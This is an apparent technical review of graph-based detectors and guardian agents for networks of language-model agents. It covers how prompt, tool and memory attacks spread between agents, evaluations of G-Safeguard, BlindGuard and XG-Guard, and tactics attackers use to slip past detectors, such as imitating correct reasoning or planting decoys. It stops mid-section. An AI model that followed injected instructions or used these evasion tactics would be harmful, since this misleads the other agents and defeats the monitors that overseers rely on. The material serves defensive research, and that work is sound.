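# Scaling graph-based defenses and guardian agents to large networks of AI agents

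## Agent networks, how attacks spread in them, and what changes with size

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a role, a memory of earlier work, and tools such as a web search or a code editor. An agent network is a set of these agents that send messages to one another. Developers build these networks so that agents can split up a large task or check each other's answers. An attacker can take control of one agent by planting instructions in its prompt, false records in its memory, or malicious text in the output of its tools, and then use its messages to mislead the other agents. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can therefore form an unsafe system, and that analyzing each agent separately cannot predict this.

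Defenses fall into three families. Graph detectors score how suspicious each agent is based on who sends what to whom, and cut the message channels of the agents they flag. Guardian agents are separate language-model agents that read the others' messages or actions and can flag or block them. Immunization prepares agents before any attack, for instance by adding to an agent's memory an invented record of it safely handling a malicious message.

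### One false answer among eight agents

Suppose eight agents, A to H, have to say whether sound travels faster in air or in water. In each round, every agent reads its incoming messages and replies. Agent A is compromised, meaning that an attacker controls it, and it argues for air, which is wrong. Before the first round, each agent writes down an answer alone, and the seven honest agents all choose water.

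Agent A writes to B and C. B writes to D and G, and D also writes to G. C exchanges messages with E and F and writes to H, which writes to G. For simplicity, assume that an honest agent changes its answer when most of the messages it has just read support a different one.

In round 1, B reads only A's message and switches to air. C reads the same message but also hears from E and F, which both answer water, so C keeps its answer. In round 2, B passes the claim to D and G. D has no other source, so it switches. G still receives "water" from H and from D, which sent its message before switching. By round 3, D's new message has arrived, so G has two messages for air and one for water, and it switches too. B, D and G are now infected agents, meaning agents that started out honest and now repeat harmful content. Four of the eight agents give the wrong answer, so a majority vote would end in a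 tie.

G never received a message from the attacker. Cutting A's two channels after round 1 would not have protected G, because B already carried the claim by then.

Real models do not count votes this neatly, and a bad argument can also persuade them. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript from a network of six agents, two of them compromised, that had to judge whether the first law of thermodynamics states that energy cannot be created or destroyed. One honest agent first said this was true and gave the textbook reason. A compromised agent kept insisting that the statement was false because it left out that energy can change form. By the fourth round the honest agent had accepted this objection, and in the tenth it was making the same argument itself.

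### Nodes, edges and density

Researchers draw an agent network as a graph. Each agent is a node, and each message channel is a directed edge, an arrow from the sender to the receiver. Two agents that message each other need two edges. The example above has eight nodes and eleven edges.

A network's topology is the pattern of its edges. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, and in a cycle, the last agent also passes its output to the first. A tree branches out from a root. In a star, the agents communicate through one central agent, the hub. In a complete graph, or full mesh, every agent communicates directly with every other agent. A random graph has edges between randomly chosen pairs of agents.

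In a complete graph of N agents, each agent writes to all the others, so there are N(N−1) directed edges. Eight agents have 56 edges and eighty have 6,320. If each agent instead has a fixed number d of outgoing links, the total is Nd. With three links each, eight agents have 24 edges and eighty have 240. Increasing the number of agents tenfold therefore multiplies the edges by ten when the number of links per agent is fixed, and by more than a hundred in the complete graph.

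Density is the number of edges divided by the N(N−1) that could exist among N agents. The example's density is 11/56, or about 0.2. Density can mislead when networks differ in size. At a density of 0.2, each agent writes to between one and two others on average in a network of eight, but to about sixteen in a network of eighty. If each agent writes to three others regardless of network size, density falls from 0.43 at eight agents to 0.04 at eighty.

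How fast an attack spreads also depends on topology. A false claim that moves one step per round takes 79 rounds to cross an eighty-agent chain, but only one round to reach every agent in a complete graph. In networks between these extremes, where each infected agent can infect several others, the number infected can grow exponentially at first.

### How researchers score a defense

Several measures describe how well a detector identifies compromised agents. Suppose a detector reads the eight first answers and has to flag exactly two agents, a fixed number called the detection budget. It ranks H as the most suspicious and A second, so it flags one honest agent and the compromised one.

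The base rate is the share of agents that are harmful, here one in eight, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flagged agents that are harmful, here one of two, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of honest agents that the detector flags, here one of seven, or 14%. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random compromised agent as more suspicious than a random honest one, so it depends on the whole ranking, not on which agents are flagged. A ranks above six of the seven honest agents, so the AUC is 86%, where guessing would give 50%. The same measures work for messages.

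Precision falls when attackers are rare, so a detector with a good AUC or a low false positive rate can still have poor precision. The base rate also depends on which agents a researcher counts as harmful. After round 3 of the example, it is still 12.5% if only compromised agents count, but 50% if infected agents count too.

Attack success rate (ASR) measures harm across the whole system. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a graph detector, defines it as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, so honest mistakes count too. By that definition, the ASR in the example rises from 12.5% to 50%. Wang and colleagues also gave commonsense questions to a chain of agents running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The ASR was 29.06% before any messages had passed and 45.93% after three rounds without a defense. The attack can account for at most this increase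 of about 17 points, plus any wrong answers the compromised agents gave at the start.

Elsewhere, ASR often means the share of test runs in which an attack succeeded. An ASR of 50% in that sense could come from a system that fails completely in half of the runs and is unaffected in the rest. That is a different problem from a system in which half of the agents are always wrong.

A low ASR also doesn't show that a detector flagged the right agents. In the example, a detector that cut every channel at the start would hold the ASR at 12.5%, but its false positive rate would be 100% and the agents could no longer work together. A detector that flagged only A after round 3 would have perfect precision, but the ASR would still be 50%.

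### NetSafe's test of topology and size

In *NetSafe*, Yu and colleagues tested whether the shape of a network affects how far an attack spreads. They built networks of six agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, and made one agent argue for wrong answers. The agents worked for ten rounds, answering alone in the first. The researchers then measured how often the five honest agents were right, averaged over three runs. They repeated the test with two compromised agents and with none.

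The clearest effects came on 153 simple statements that the agents had to call true or false. In every topology with one attacker, the honest agents began between 93% and 95% accurate. This is where they stood in the tenth round:

| Topology | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.68% | 84.18% | 81.37% |
| Complete graph | 93.46% | 80.39% | 58.50% |
| Cycle | 91.83% | 78.17% | 71.73% |
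| Binary tree | 92.59% | 75.03% | 63.40% |
| Star | 92.92% | 66.80% | 57.03% |

With one attacker, accuracy in the star network fell from 95.03% to 66.80%, a relative drop of 29.7%. Without an attacker, accuracy stayed near 93%, so the discussion alone did not cause the drop.

Yu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that more connected networks are more vulnerable. With one attacker, the complete graph, which is the most connected topology, did better than every other topology except the chain. This is probably because each honest agent also read messages from four other honest agents, which could outvote the attacker. With a second attacker, most of that protection disappeared, and the complete graph did almost as badly as the star. The share of false messages among those an agent reads may matter more than the number of links.

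In the star, the attacker sat at the hub, the best place from which to reach everyone, while in the chain it sat at one end. When the researchers moved the star's attacker to the edge, in a test on commonsense questions, final accuracy rose only from 53.54% to 55.46%, so the hub position was probably not the main cause of the star's drop. The "star" also does not seem to have been a plain star. Yu and colleagues report an efficiency score (the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by the distance between them) of 0.833. A plain star of six agents would score 0.667, while a hub whose outer agents also form a ring gives exactly 0.833. The 29.7% drop therefore probably comes from a denser network than a plain star.

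The type of task and the model made at least as much difference as the topology. On grade-school math problems the star lost only about two points, and nearly all agents kept recognizing biased statements as biased. When Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, replaced GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on the true-or-false test ended far lower, at 28.57% in the chain and 9.43% in the star. These are all 2024 models, well behind those agents run on today.

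To test the effect of size, Yu and colleagues added honest agents while keeping a single attacker. Accuracy rose at first, as one would expect if the added agents diluted the attacker's influence, but in the star it peaked at 74.88% with seven honest agents and fell to 71.1% with nine. The binary tree also improved and then declined slightly. The researchers call this a "security bottleneck" and recommend smaller systems. A drop of a few points in networks that stopped at about ten agents is weak support for that recommendation, and we can infer little from it about a network of a hundred.

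Newer work makes a general ranking of topologies look less likely. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 designs on browser, desktop and coding tasks, and found that the effect of a topology depended on the model and the task. Results also varied widely within one topology. A star network of GPT-4o agents completed 3% of harmful browser tasks when a coordinator approved every step, and 38% when the coordinator divided the work between two specialists. A single agent completed 10%. The study tested harmful requests from a malicious user, with no compromised agent inside the network, so it does not directly contradict *NetSafe*. It does suggest that an attack's success depends heavily on factors other than topology.

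### How large agent networks are in 2026

Tests on six or eight agents are normal in this field. *AgentSafe* (2025), which presents another defense, used networks of 4 to 10 agents. Companies now run much larger networks.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a live internal platform with more than 100 always-on agents, each acting for a person. They post in a public forum, send direct messages and trade with one another. In one test, a single malicious message passed through all six agents in a test group, collected private data from each, and kept circulating for over twelve minutes. In another, a false accusation in the forum drew 299 comments from 42 agents, several times the number of agents in any *NetSafe* network. Neither test shows an attack taking over the whole platform, and a small fraction of the agents adopted security-related habits that limited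 the spread.

Software projects have used more agents. In January 2026 Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, had run hundreds of agents at once on a single project, including a web browser built from scratch. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, put the browser's total at thousands of parallel agents, though Lin's figure is hundreds at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, a Chinese open-weight model, can direct up to 300 sub-agents.

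These networks are large but often sparse. Cursor first let its agents coordinate as equals through a shared file, and twenty of them slowed to the pace of two or three. It then switched to a hierarchy in which planners hand out tasks and workers do not coordinate with each other. A network of 300 sub-agents that exchange messages only with one coordinator has 600 directed edges, compared with 89,700 if the sub-agents all messaged one another instead.

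However, a count of message channels can miss some of the traffic. Cursor's workers all push changes to the same code, so one worker can read what another has written without any message passing between them. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a feature of its Antigravity coding tool, makes the sharing explicit by having named agents coordinate on a shared message board. If every agent reads every post, such a board is close to a complete graph, regardless of how the agents are formally organized.

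## G-Safeguard: a detector trained on eight agents and run on eighty

G-Safeguard is a supervised graph detector, meaning it learns from example conversations in which every agent is labeled as attacked or not. Wang and colleagues presented it in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They trained it on networks of eight agents and ran it, without retraining, on networks of up to eighty.

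### How the detector works

The detector runs at the end of every round. It starts by turning text into numbers with an embedding model, which converts a passage into a fixed-length list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Wang and colleagues used SentenceBERT, a small open model. Agent i's description, hᵢ, is the embedding of everything it has written so far:

hᵢ = T(all of agent i's replies)

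The messages on each edge get a description too. If agent i has sent k messages to agent j, a learned function F merges their embeddings into one list:

eᵢⱼ = F(T(m₁), …, T(mₖ))

F ignores the order of messages and accepts any number of them, so it works whether two agents have talked once or ten times.

A graph neural network (GNN) then updates each agent's description from the agents that write to it:

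hᵢ′ = COMB(hᵢ, AGGR{ψ(hⱼ, eⱼᵢ) : j writes to i})

Here ψ combines a sender's description with the messages it sent, AGGR merges the results from all senders, and COMB combines the merged result with agent i's own description. Each such update is called a layer. With two layers, an agent's description also reflects the agents that write to its senders.

For ψ, Wang and colleagues follow a design that Chen and Chen (2021) introduced in *Edge-Featured Graph Attention Network*. It gives each neighbor a score sᵢⱼ, computed from both agents' descriptions and the edge between them. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

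wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The update then takes a weighted sum over the neighbors, so some neighbors can count for much more than others.

After the last layer, a learned function f reduces each agent's description to one number, and the sigmoid function σ converts that number into the probability that the agent is attacked:

pᵢ = σ(f(hᵢ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(hᵢ)))

A value of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%.

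Training adjusts all the learned parts to reduce the cross-entropy loss. With yᵢ = 1 for an attacked agent and 0 for an honest one, the loss for one agent in one round is:

−[yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The loss is about 0.13 when the detector gives a real attacker an 88% probability of being one, and about 2.13 when it gives 12%. Training minimizes the average loss over agents and rounds.

It is unclear how Wang and colleagues labeled infected agents. In their equations, the set of attacked agents grows from round to round, but their training data comes from conversations in which they assigned the attacker role to certain agents at the start. If they labeled only those agents, the detector learns not to flag the infected agents that pass the claim on.

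The last step is edge pruning. Before the next round, the system deletes every edge that starts at a flagged agent:

edges(t+1) ← edges(t+1) − {edges that start at a flagged agent}

A flagged agent can still read messages, but no other agent reads what it writes. To stop the claim completely in the speed-of-sound example, a detector would have to flag A from its first answer, before the agents exchange any messages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent the initial compromise, and that some agents may already be infected by the time it identifies an attacker.

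### Tests on small networks

Wang and colleagues generated the training conversations with GPT-4o-mini agents, on graphs with densities from 0.2 to 1. They then tested the detector on chains, trees, stars and random graphs, using five language models from 2024 and three kinds of attack:

- In prompt attacks, the compromised agents' instructions told them to argue for a supplied wrong answer or, on math problems, to contradict everyone else. The questions came from a commonsense test, from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and from a set of grade-school math problems.
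- In tool attacks, a compromised agent found an instruction hidden in a tool's output and passed it on. The researchers kept only cases that had failed against GPT-4o-mini directly.
- In memory attacks, false passages in an agent's context misled it, and it then tried to convince the others.

They don't state how many agents were compromised, but Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, describe using exactly three "following G-Safeguard".

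The table shows how many percentage points the defense cut ASR (the share of agents behaving wrongly or maliciously) after three rounds, averaged over the four topologies from the published results. A negative number means ASR was higher with the defense on.

| Model | Commonsense | MMLU | Math | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.1 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 34.1 | 5.9 |
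| GPT-4o | 13.6 | 13.4 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.1 | 26.0 | 4.9 | 13.6 | 28.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.7 | 23.5 | 1.0 | −6.7 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.0 | 33.9 | 0.9 | 15.7 | 21.4 |
| All five | 21.3 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 15.0 |

(For memory attacks, Wang and colleagues report an average of 16.27 points. One of their entries repeats a figure from the tool-attack column, and correcting it gives 15.0.)

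The defense clearly worked against prompt attacks on the commonsense and MMLU questions, including on models that contributed no training data. It had little to fix on math problems, because the attackers rarely changed another agent's answer.

Against tool attacks, however, much of the average gain comes from GPT-4o-mini, the model used to generate the training data. Without it, the average gain falls from 12.7 points to 7.3. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, ASR rose in all four topologies when the defense was on: from 20.83% to 29.16% in the chain, 25.86% to 29.31% in the tree, 16.67% to 25.00% in the star and 17.50% to 24.16% in the random graph. The samples are small. The percentages fit totals of 116 to 120 agents per topology, so each rise is four to ten agents, but a rise in all four topologies is hard to dismiss as noise. Overall, ASR rose in eight of the 100 combinations of model, topology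 and dataset.

Wang and colleagues don't explain the rises. The detector may have flagged honest Claude agents, and the pruning then removed the messages that would have contradicted the attacker. In the speed-of-sound example, C resisted A's claim because E and F both told it otherwise. If the detector cut off E and F by mistake, C would have only A's message and would switch.

On most of the prompt-attack tests, the defended agents ended up about as accurate as they had been alone. In the GPT-4o-mini star, 29.06% of agents were wrong on commonsense questions before exchanging any messages, and the same share were wrong after three defended rounds. That is a good result for security, but agents that never communicated would presumably have done as well. The math results are more encouraging, because the share of defended agents that were wrong in the Llama star fell from 10.96% to 4.26%,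 so useful messages were still getting through.

There is less direct evidence about the detector. Wang and colleagues report that it identified attackers with more than 75% accuracy in most memory-attack tests, and more than 80% in networks whose agents had different roles. If accuracy means the share of agents classified correctly, and three agents in eight are compromised, a detector that labels every agent honest would score 62.5%. Miao and colleagues later measured AUCs of 94% to 100% on attack types the detector was trained on, but only 60% to 64% on an unseen type.

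### From 20 to 80 agents

Generating training data from large networks is expensive, so Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a detector trained on small ones would transfer. They applied the eight-agent version to five larger sizes. Each cell gives ASR without the defense, then with it:

| Agents | Before any messages | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% / 0% | 6.67% / 0% | 18.67% / 0% | 25.93% / 0% |
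| 35 | 0% / 0% | 10.37% / 2.33% | 23.71% / 2.96% | 26.66% / 3.04% |
| 50 | 0% / 0% | 7.00% / 0% | 15.00% / 0% | 23.00% / 3.50% |
| 65 | 9.62% / 6.92% | 32.69% / 8.46% | 44.62% / 9.62% | 50.77% / 11.54% |
| 80 | 0.31% / 0.31% | 5.29% / 1.25% | 17.50% / 2.50% | 22.81% / 2.19% |

At every size, far fewer agents were wrong with the defense on. The reduction after three rounds ranged from 19.5 points (50 agents) to 39.2 points (65 agents) and showed no sign of shrinking as networks grew. In the networks of 20 and 50 agents, no agent was wrong after round 1, which suggests that the detector caught the attackers from their first replies.

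Wang and colleagues conclude that the detector does not lose performance on larger networks. The experiment can't support that conclusion, partly because they don't give the number of attackers, the language model, the density of the graphs or the number of runs. It is also unclear which attack they tested. Their introduction describes the test as prompt injection, while a reader's blog review, *[PaRev] G-Safeguard* (2026), labels the accompanying plot as PoisonRAG, the memory attack.

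The percentages give some clues to the number of runs and the share of attackers. All eight figures for 65 agents are fractions of 260, such as 132/260 for 50.77%. The figures for 50 agents fit a total of 200, and all but one of those for 80 agents fit 320. These totals could come from five runs in which a fifth of the agents were attackers and weren't counted, or from four runs in which every agent was counted. Five runs seems more likely because the undefended 35-agent figures fit 135, which is five times 27, whereas four runs of 35 agents would give 140. My best guess is therefore five runs per size, with 20% to 23% of the agents compromised, though the 20-agent figures don't fit this pattern.

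If it is right, the 260 answers from five runs amount to far fewer than 260 independent observations, because agents in one run answer the same question and influence each other. One or two hard questions, or attackers in influential positions, could then explain why undefended ASR was twice as high at 65 agents as at 50 or 80. Before any messages had passed in the 65-agent runs, 9.62% of agents were already wrong in the undefended runs and 6.92% in the defended ones, which accounts for about 2.7 points of the 39-point gap.

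A bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues mainly measured ASR at these sizes, alongside the accuracy of the agents' replies. They report no AUC, precision or false positive rate, so we don't know how many honest agents the detector silenced. Cutting every channel before the first exchange would probably have kept ASR at 0% for 20, 35 and 50 agents and at 0.31% for 80, which equals or beats G-Safeguard at all four sizes. Given the math results on small networks, I don't think the detector did anything this crude, but we can't rule out heavy over-pruning from the scaling test.

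Three rounds is also a short test for a large network. With 65 agents, the attack success rate with the defense on was still rising by one to two points per round when the experiment ended.

### Why a GNN runs at any size but may not stay accurate

An ordinary classifier built for eight agents would have eight input slots, so it couldn't accept a ninth agent. A GNN doesn't have this limit because it applies the same small set of learned functions to every agent, and its aggregation step accepts any number of senders. The number of weights depends on the length of the embeddings, not on the number of agents. Wang and colleagues could therefore run their detector on eighty agents without changing anything.

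Its outputs may no longer be right, though. In *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) describe a node's surroundings by its d-pattern, which captures everything a GNN with d layers can use to tell nodes apart. When all nodes have the same features, a node's 1-pattern is its degree, meaning its number of neighbors, and its 2-pattern adds the degrees of those neighbors. A GNN with d layers must give the same output for two nodes with the same d-pattern. But Yehudai and colleagues proved that a slightly deeper GNN can assign any output to each pattern, independently of the rest. So a GNN that gets the patterns in small graphs right may still get new patterns wrong.

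Their theorem for node classification puts a number on this. Let P₁(A) be the share of nodes in small graphs whose pattern belongs to some set A, and P₂(A) the same share in large graphs. For any task that a GNN can solve, and any small error ε, there is a GNN with an error below ε on the small graphs and an error on the large graphs of:

Δ(ε) = the largest P₂(A) among all sets A with P₁(A) < ε

A GNN trained on small graphs can look nearly perfect in training even if it is wrong about every pattern that is very rare in those graphs but common in large ones.

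How a larger network affects the detector depends on how the number of links grows. In a network of eight, an agent can receive messages from at most seven others, so the training data contains no agent with more than seven senders. In a random graph of eighty agents with a density of 0.2, the lowest in G-Safeguard's training data, more than 99% of agents have over seven. If the number of senders were all that mattered, a detector could be perfect on eight agents and wrong about nearly all eighty. But if every agent has three senders at both sizes, this argument gives no reason to expect the detector to do worse. The density of the large test networks is unreported, which is therefore a serious gap.

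The theorem proves that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Yehudai and colleagues tested whether it does on random graphs. They trained GNNs on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes to reproduce the outputs of another GNN, so that a perfect solution always existed. When they tested on graphs of up to 150 nodes with the same density, errors grew with size. When they lowered the density to keep the average degree constant, the GNNs did much better. They also varied the density of graphs with 100 nodes, and the error was lowest at a density of 0.15, where the average degree was close to that of the training graphs. Changes in degree seem to have increased the error more than size itself did.

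G-Safeguard differs from these GNNs in ways that could help it. Yehudai and colleagues' networks add up the contributions of all neighbors, so the total grows with degree. G-Safeguard takes a weighted average instead, using softmax weights that add up to one. Suppose a harmful message counts as 1, an honest one counts as 0, and all senders have equal weight. An agent with one harmful sender in three gets a sum of 1 and an average of 0.33. With ten in thirty, the sum rises to 10 but the average is still 0.33. Averaging thus keeps the input stable when the share of harmful senders stays the same. But a lone attacker's influence on its neighbors' descriptions fades as they gain links, because one harmful sender in thirty gives an average of only 0.03.

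The detector also uses each agent's own text, so the number of neighbors may hardly matter if an attacker's replies are enough to identify it. The theory also assumes that nodes fall into a limited set of categories and that edges are two-way and have no features, while G-Safeguard uses continuous embeddings and messages on directed edges. The theorem is therefore a reason to test the detector, but it doesn't imply that the detector will fail.

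Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether GNNs trained on small graphs work on larger ones. *GraphUniverse* (2025) reports that GNNs trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes lost only about 2% on graphs of up to 700 when classifying individual nodes, which is also G-Safeguard's task. Some of the same models failed at counting triangles across a whole graph. *Going with the Flow* (2025), which used GNNs to estimate each player's influence in a cooperative game, found that models trained on 20-node graphs did worse at 100 nodes than models trained on 50-node graphs. G-Safeguard was trained on even smaller networks, of eight agents, and run on networks ten times that size.

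Uneven degrees may be especially hard to handle. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) trained models to predict how activity changes over time on graphs of 64 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 8,192. Large differences in degree between nodes limited how well the models transferred. Among agent networks, the star is the obvious worry, because its hub goes from 7 senders in a network of eight to 79 in a network of eighty, while each outer agent still has one. An attacker who takes over the hub therefore controls the agent whose inputs have changed the most since training.

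*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists as an open question which features of a graph determine, in general, whether a GNN will transfer to a new size. Adding a few labeled large graphs to the training data may partly solve the problem. Yehudai and colleagues found that adding between one and ten improved accuracy on large graphs. Wang and colleagues didn't try this, though labeling a few conversations among eighty agents would take far less work than producing a full training set.

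### The claim about constantly changing topologies

Because the detector worked on several topologies and sizes, Wang and colleagues infer that it should also work when a network's topology keeps changing. The design allows for this because the detector builds a new graph every round, stores nothing about particular positions in the network, and can describe an edge from however many messages it has carried.

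However, the experiment compared different networks and, apart from the pruning, kept each network's links fixed during a run. It therefore can't reveal the problems that arise when a network changes as it runs. An agent that joins in round 10 has given one reply when its neighbors have given ten, a mixture that would be missing from training conversations in which all agents start together. A compromised agent that gets new contacts every round can reach several honest agents before the detector flags it. Pruning also gets harder, because a cut can stay in place in a fixed network, but a coordinator that assigns new links each round has to keep a list of flagged agents. An attacker who can restart an agent under a new name may get around that list.

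The use of GNNs in other fields gives some reason for caution. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), models trained on one power grid transfer poorly to a grid with a different topology, and fraud detectors get worse as patterns of fraud change. Some newer defenses are designed to account for change. In *TopoSHIELD*, for example, Huang, Wang and colleagues cite the limitations of static defenses and use a GNN that tracks interactions over time as well as across the network.

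Researchers could test Wang and colleagues' inference directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would keep the network size, language model and questions fixed, rewire a set share of the links between rounds, and measure the AUC and false positive rate as they increased that share.

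## BlindGuard and XG-Guard: detectors that learn only from normal behavior

BlindGuard and XG-Guard train on conversations without an attacker, then flag the agents that differ most from the rest of their network. G-Safeguard, by contrast, can only learn from conversations in which someone has marked the attackers. Miao and colleagues presented BlindGuard in July 2026, a year after G-Safeguard.

### Why labeled attacks are scarce

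Researchers can produce labels by planting attackers in their own test networks, but a company that runs agents has few confirmed attacks to learn from. Miao and colleagues argue that real attacks are rare and disguised and keep changing, so a detector trained on one type may miss the next. Labeling is also slow, and Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) note in *MAADBench*, a benchmark of agent conversations with a label on every step, that such detailed labels are often expensive to obtain for agents in real use.

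The shortage of labels may matter less than this suggests. When Ma and colleagues gave G-Safeguard only 5% of the labeled errors, its AUC was 79.7%, compared with 83.4% when it had all of them. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model can label every conversation automatically. But the model it used as a judge agreed only moderately with a second judge, GPT-5 (a kappa of about 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The judge also rated whole conversations, so its labels don't identify the agent at fault.

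To train a detector only on normal behavior, someone has to be confident that no attacker took part in the training conversations.

### How BlindGuard scores an agent

BlindGuard starts with xᵢ, the SentenceBERT embedding of agent i's reply. It then describes the agent at three levels:

- own features: xᵢ
- neighborhood features: nᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, a weighted sum over the agent's neighbors
- whole-network features: m = (1/N) Σₖ xₖ, the average over all N agents

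A small neural network g combines the three into one description, zᵢ = g(xᵢ, nᵢ, m). The whole-network average m is the same for every agent, but g can compare each agent with it. An attacker whose neighbors all repeat its claim may resemble them and still be far from the whole-network average.

To train g without real attacks, Miao and colleagues make artificial ones. They pick some honest agents at random and add noise to their embeddings:

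x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + α‖xᵢ‖u

Here ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of the embedding, u is a random direction of length one, and α sets the amount of noise. With hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to xᵢ, so the cosine similarity between the original and the noisy version is about 1/√(1 + α²). (Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones.) Miao and colleagues use α = 0.8, which gives a similarity of 0.78. With α = 0.03, the similarity is above 0.999, so the "anomaly" is almost identical to the honest reply, and in one test the detector's AUC fell from 75.1% to 52.4%. With α = 10, the similarity is only 0.1, and the AUC was 62.7%, probably because training on such obvious anomalies does little to help the detector recognize subtle ones.

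Contrastive training then adjusts g so that honest agents get similar descriptions and the noisy ones end up elsewhere. For two agents i and j with the same label, the loss is:

−ln[exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / (exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) + Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ))]

The sum runs over agents k with the other label, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.5 and there is one noisy agent. If an honest agent has a similarity of 0.9 to another honest agent and 0.2 to the noisy one, the loss is 0.22. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss is 1.62.

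In use, an agent's anomaly score is its negative average similarity to all agents:

score(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

BlindGuard flags the three agents with the highest scores and, like G-Safeguard, removes the edges that start at them.

The score depends on most agents still being honest. In the speed-of-sound example, suppose two replies have a similarity of 0.9 if they give the same answer and 0.5 if they don't. Before the agents exchange any messages, agent A's average similarity to the other seven is 0.5, while each honest agent's is 0.84, so A stands out. After round 3, four agents answer "air" and four answer "water", and all eight average 0.67. If one more agent switches to "air", the three agents still giving the right answer become the most anomalous, and BlindGuard would cut them off.

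Much of the signal is already in the embeddings before any training. Miao and colleagues also applied the score directly to SentenceBERT embeddings. Averaged over four topologies, the AUC on prompt attacks with commonsense questions was 69.8%, compared with 78.9% for BlindGuard. On memory attacks the gap was only two points.

### BlindGuard against G-Safeguard

The main tests used eight GPT-4o-mini agents, three of them compromised. The published ASR figures fit 60 questions per test and count only the five honest agents. Averaged over chain, tree, star and random topologies, the results after three rounds were:

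| Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, G-Safeguard | ASR, BlindGuard | AUC, G-Safeguard | AUC, BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, commonsense | 41.9% | 19.1% | 24.9% | 99.7% | 78.9% |
| Prompt, MMLU | 37.6% | 18.5% | 21.8% | 98.9% | 85.2% |
| Prompt, math | 11.9% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 98.7% | 68.7% |
| Tool | 44.1% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 99.6% | 86.3% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 22.8% | 3.9% | 8.4% | 99.7% | 82.7% |
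| Memory, commonsense | 24.8% | 5.3% | 8.2% | 95.1% | 74.7% |

BlindGuard is clearly the weaker detector when G-Safeguard has seen the attack type in training. The gap in ASR is smaller than the gap in AUC because ASR also counts mistakes that the attack didn't cause. On the commonsense prompt attacks, ASR was still 19.1% even though G-Safeguard found nearly every attacker. BlindGuard achieved about three-quarters of G-Safeguard's reduction in ASR.

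It was not always the best detector trained without labels. DOMINANT, a general-purpose graph anomaly detector from 2019, had a slightly higher average AUC on tool attacks and math problems, but did worse than random guessing on the commonsense prompt attacks.

The case for BlindGuard rests mainly on a transfer test. Miao and colleagues trained both detectors on the prompt-attack data and tested them on memory attacks:

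| Topology | AUC, G-Safeguard | AUC, BlindGuard | ASR, G-Safeguard | ASR, BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 59.56% | 73.33% | 19.00% | 9.00% |
| Tree | 60.44% | 78.67% | 16.70% | 8.00% |
| Star | 64.00% | 75.56% | 10.67% | 7.33% |
| Random | 60.44% | 78.22% | 13.33% | 13.33% |

G-Safeguard's AUC fell by over 30 points, while BlindGuard did about as well as before. This test covered one pair of attack types in one direction, and both attacks used commonsense questions, so normal behavior hardly changed between training and testing. But Yu, Jiang and colleagues found an even larger failure with a different pair. After training on tool attacks, G-Safeguard had an AUC of 33.1% on commonsense memory attacks, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

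Miao and colleagues also tried two ways to fool BlindGuard. In one, the attackers imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for a wrong one, and the AUC stayed between 76% and 84%. In the other, one attacker wrote something unrelated to draw attention away from the other attackers. ASR was still slightly lower with BlindGuard than with G-Safeguard in the chain, star and random networks.

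### What XG-Guard adds

A detector that embeds only whole replies can miss a short malicious phrase in a long, harmless text. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore built XG-Guard to embed each token (a word or part of a word) as well as the whole reply, as described in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Several of them also worked on BlindGuard.

XG-Guard passes both kinds of embedding through a GNN, then adds the original embedding back so that the neighbors' messages don't obscure the agent's own. It averages the results over all agents to get the conversation's "theme", once for whole replies and once for tokens. Each agent gets one score for how far its reply is from the reply theme and another for how far its tokens are, on average, from the token theme.

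Simply averaging the two scores works badly, because a few strange tokens can pull the token theme toward the attackers, and then the honest agents look strange. XG-Guard instead rescales both scores to a common scale and combines them like this:

final score = reply score + c × token score

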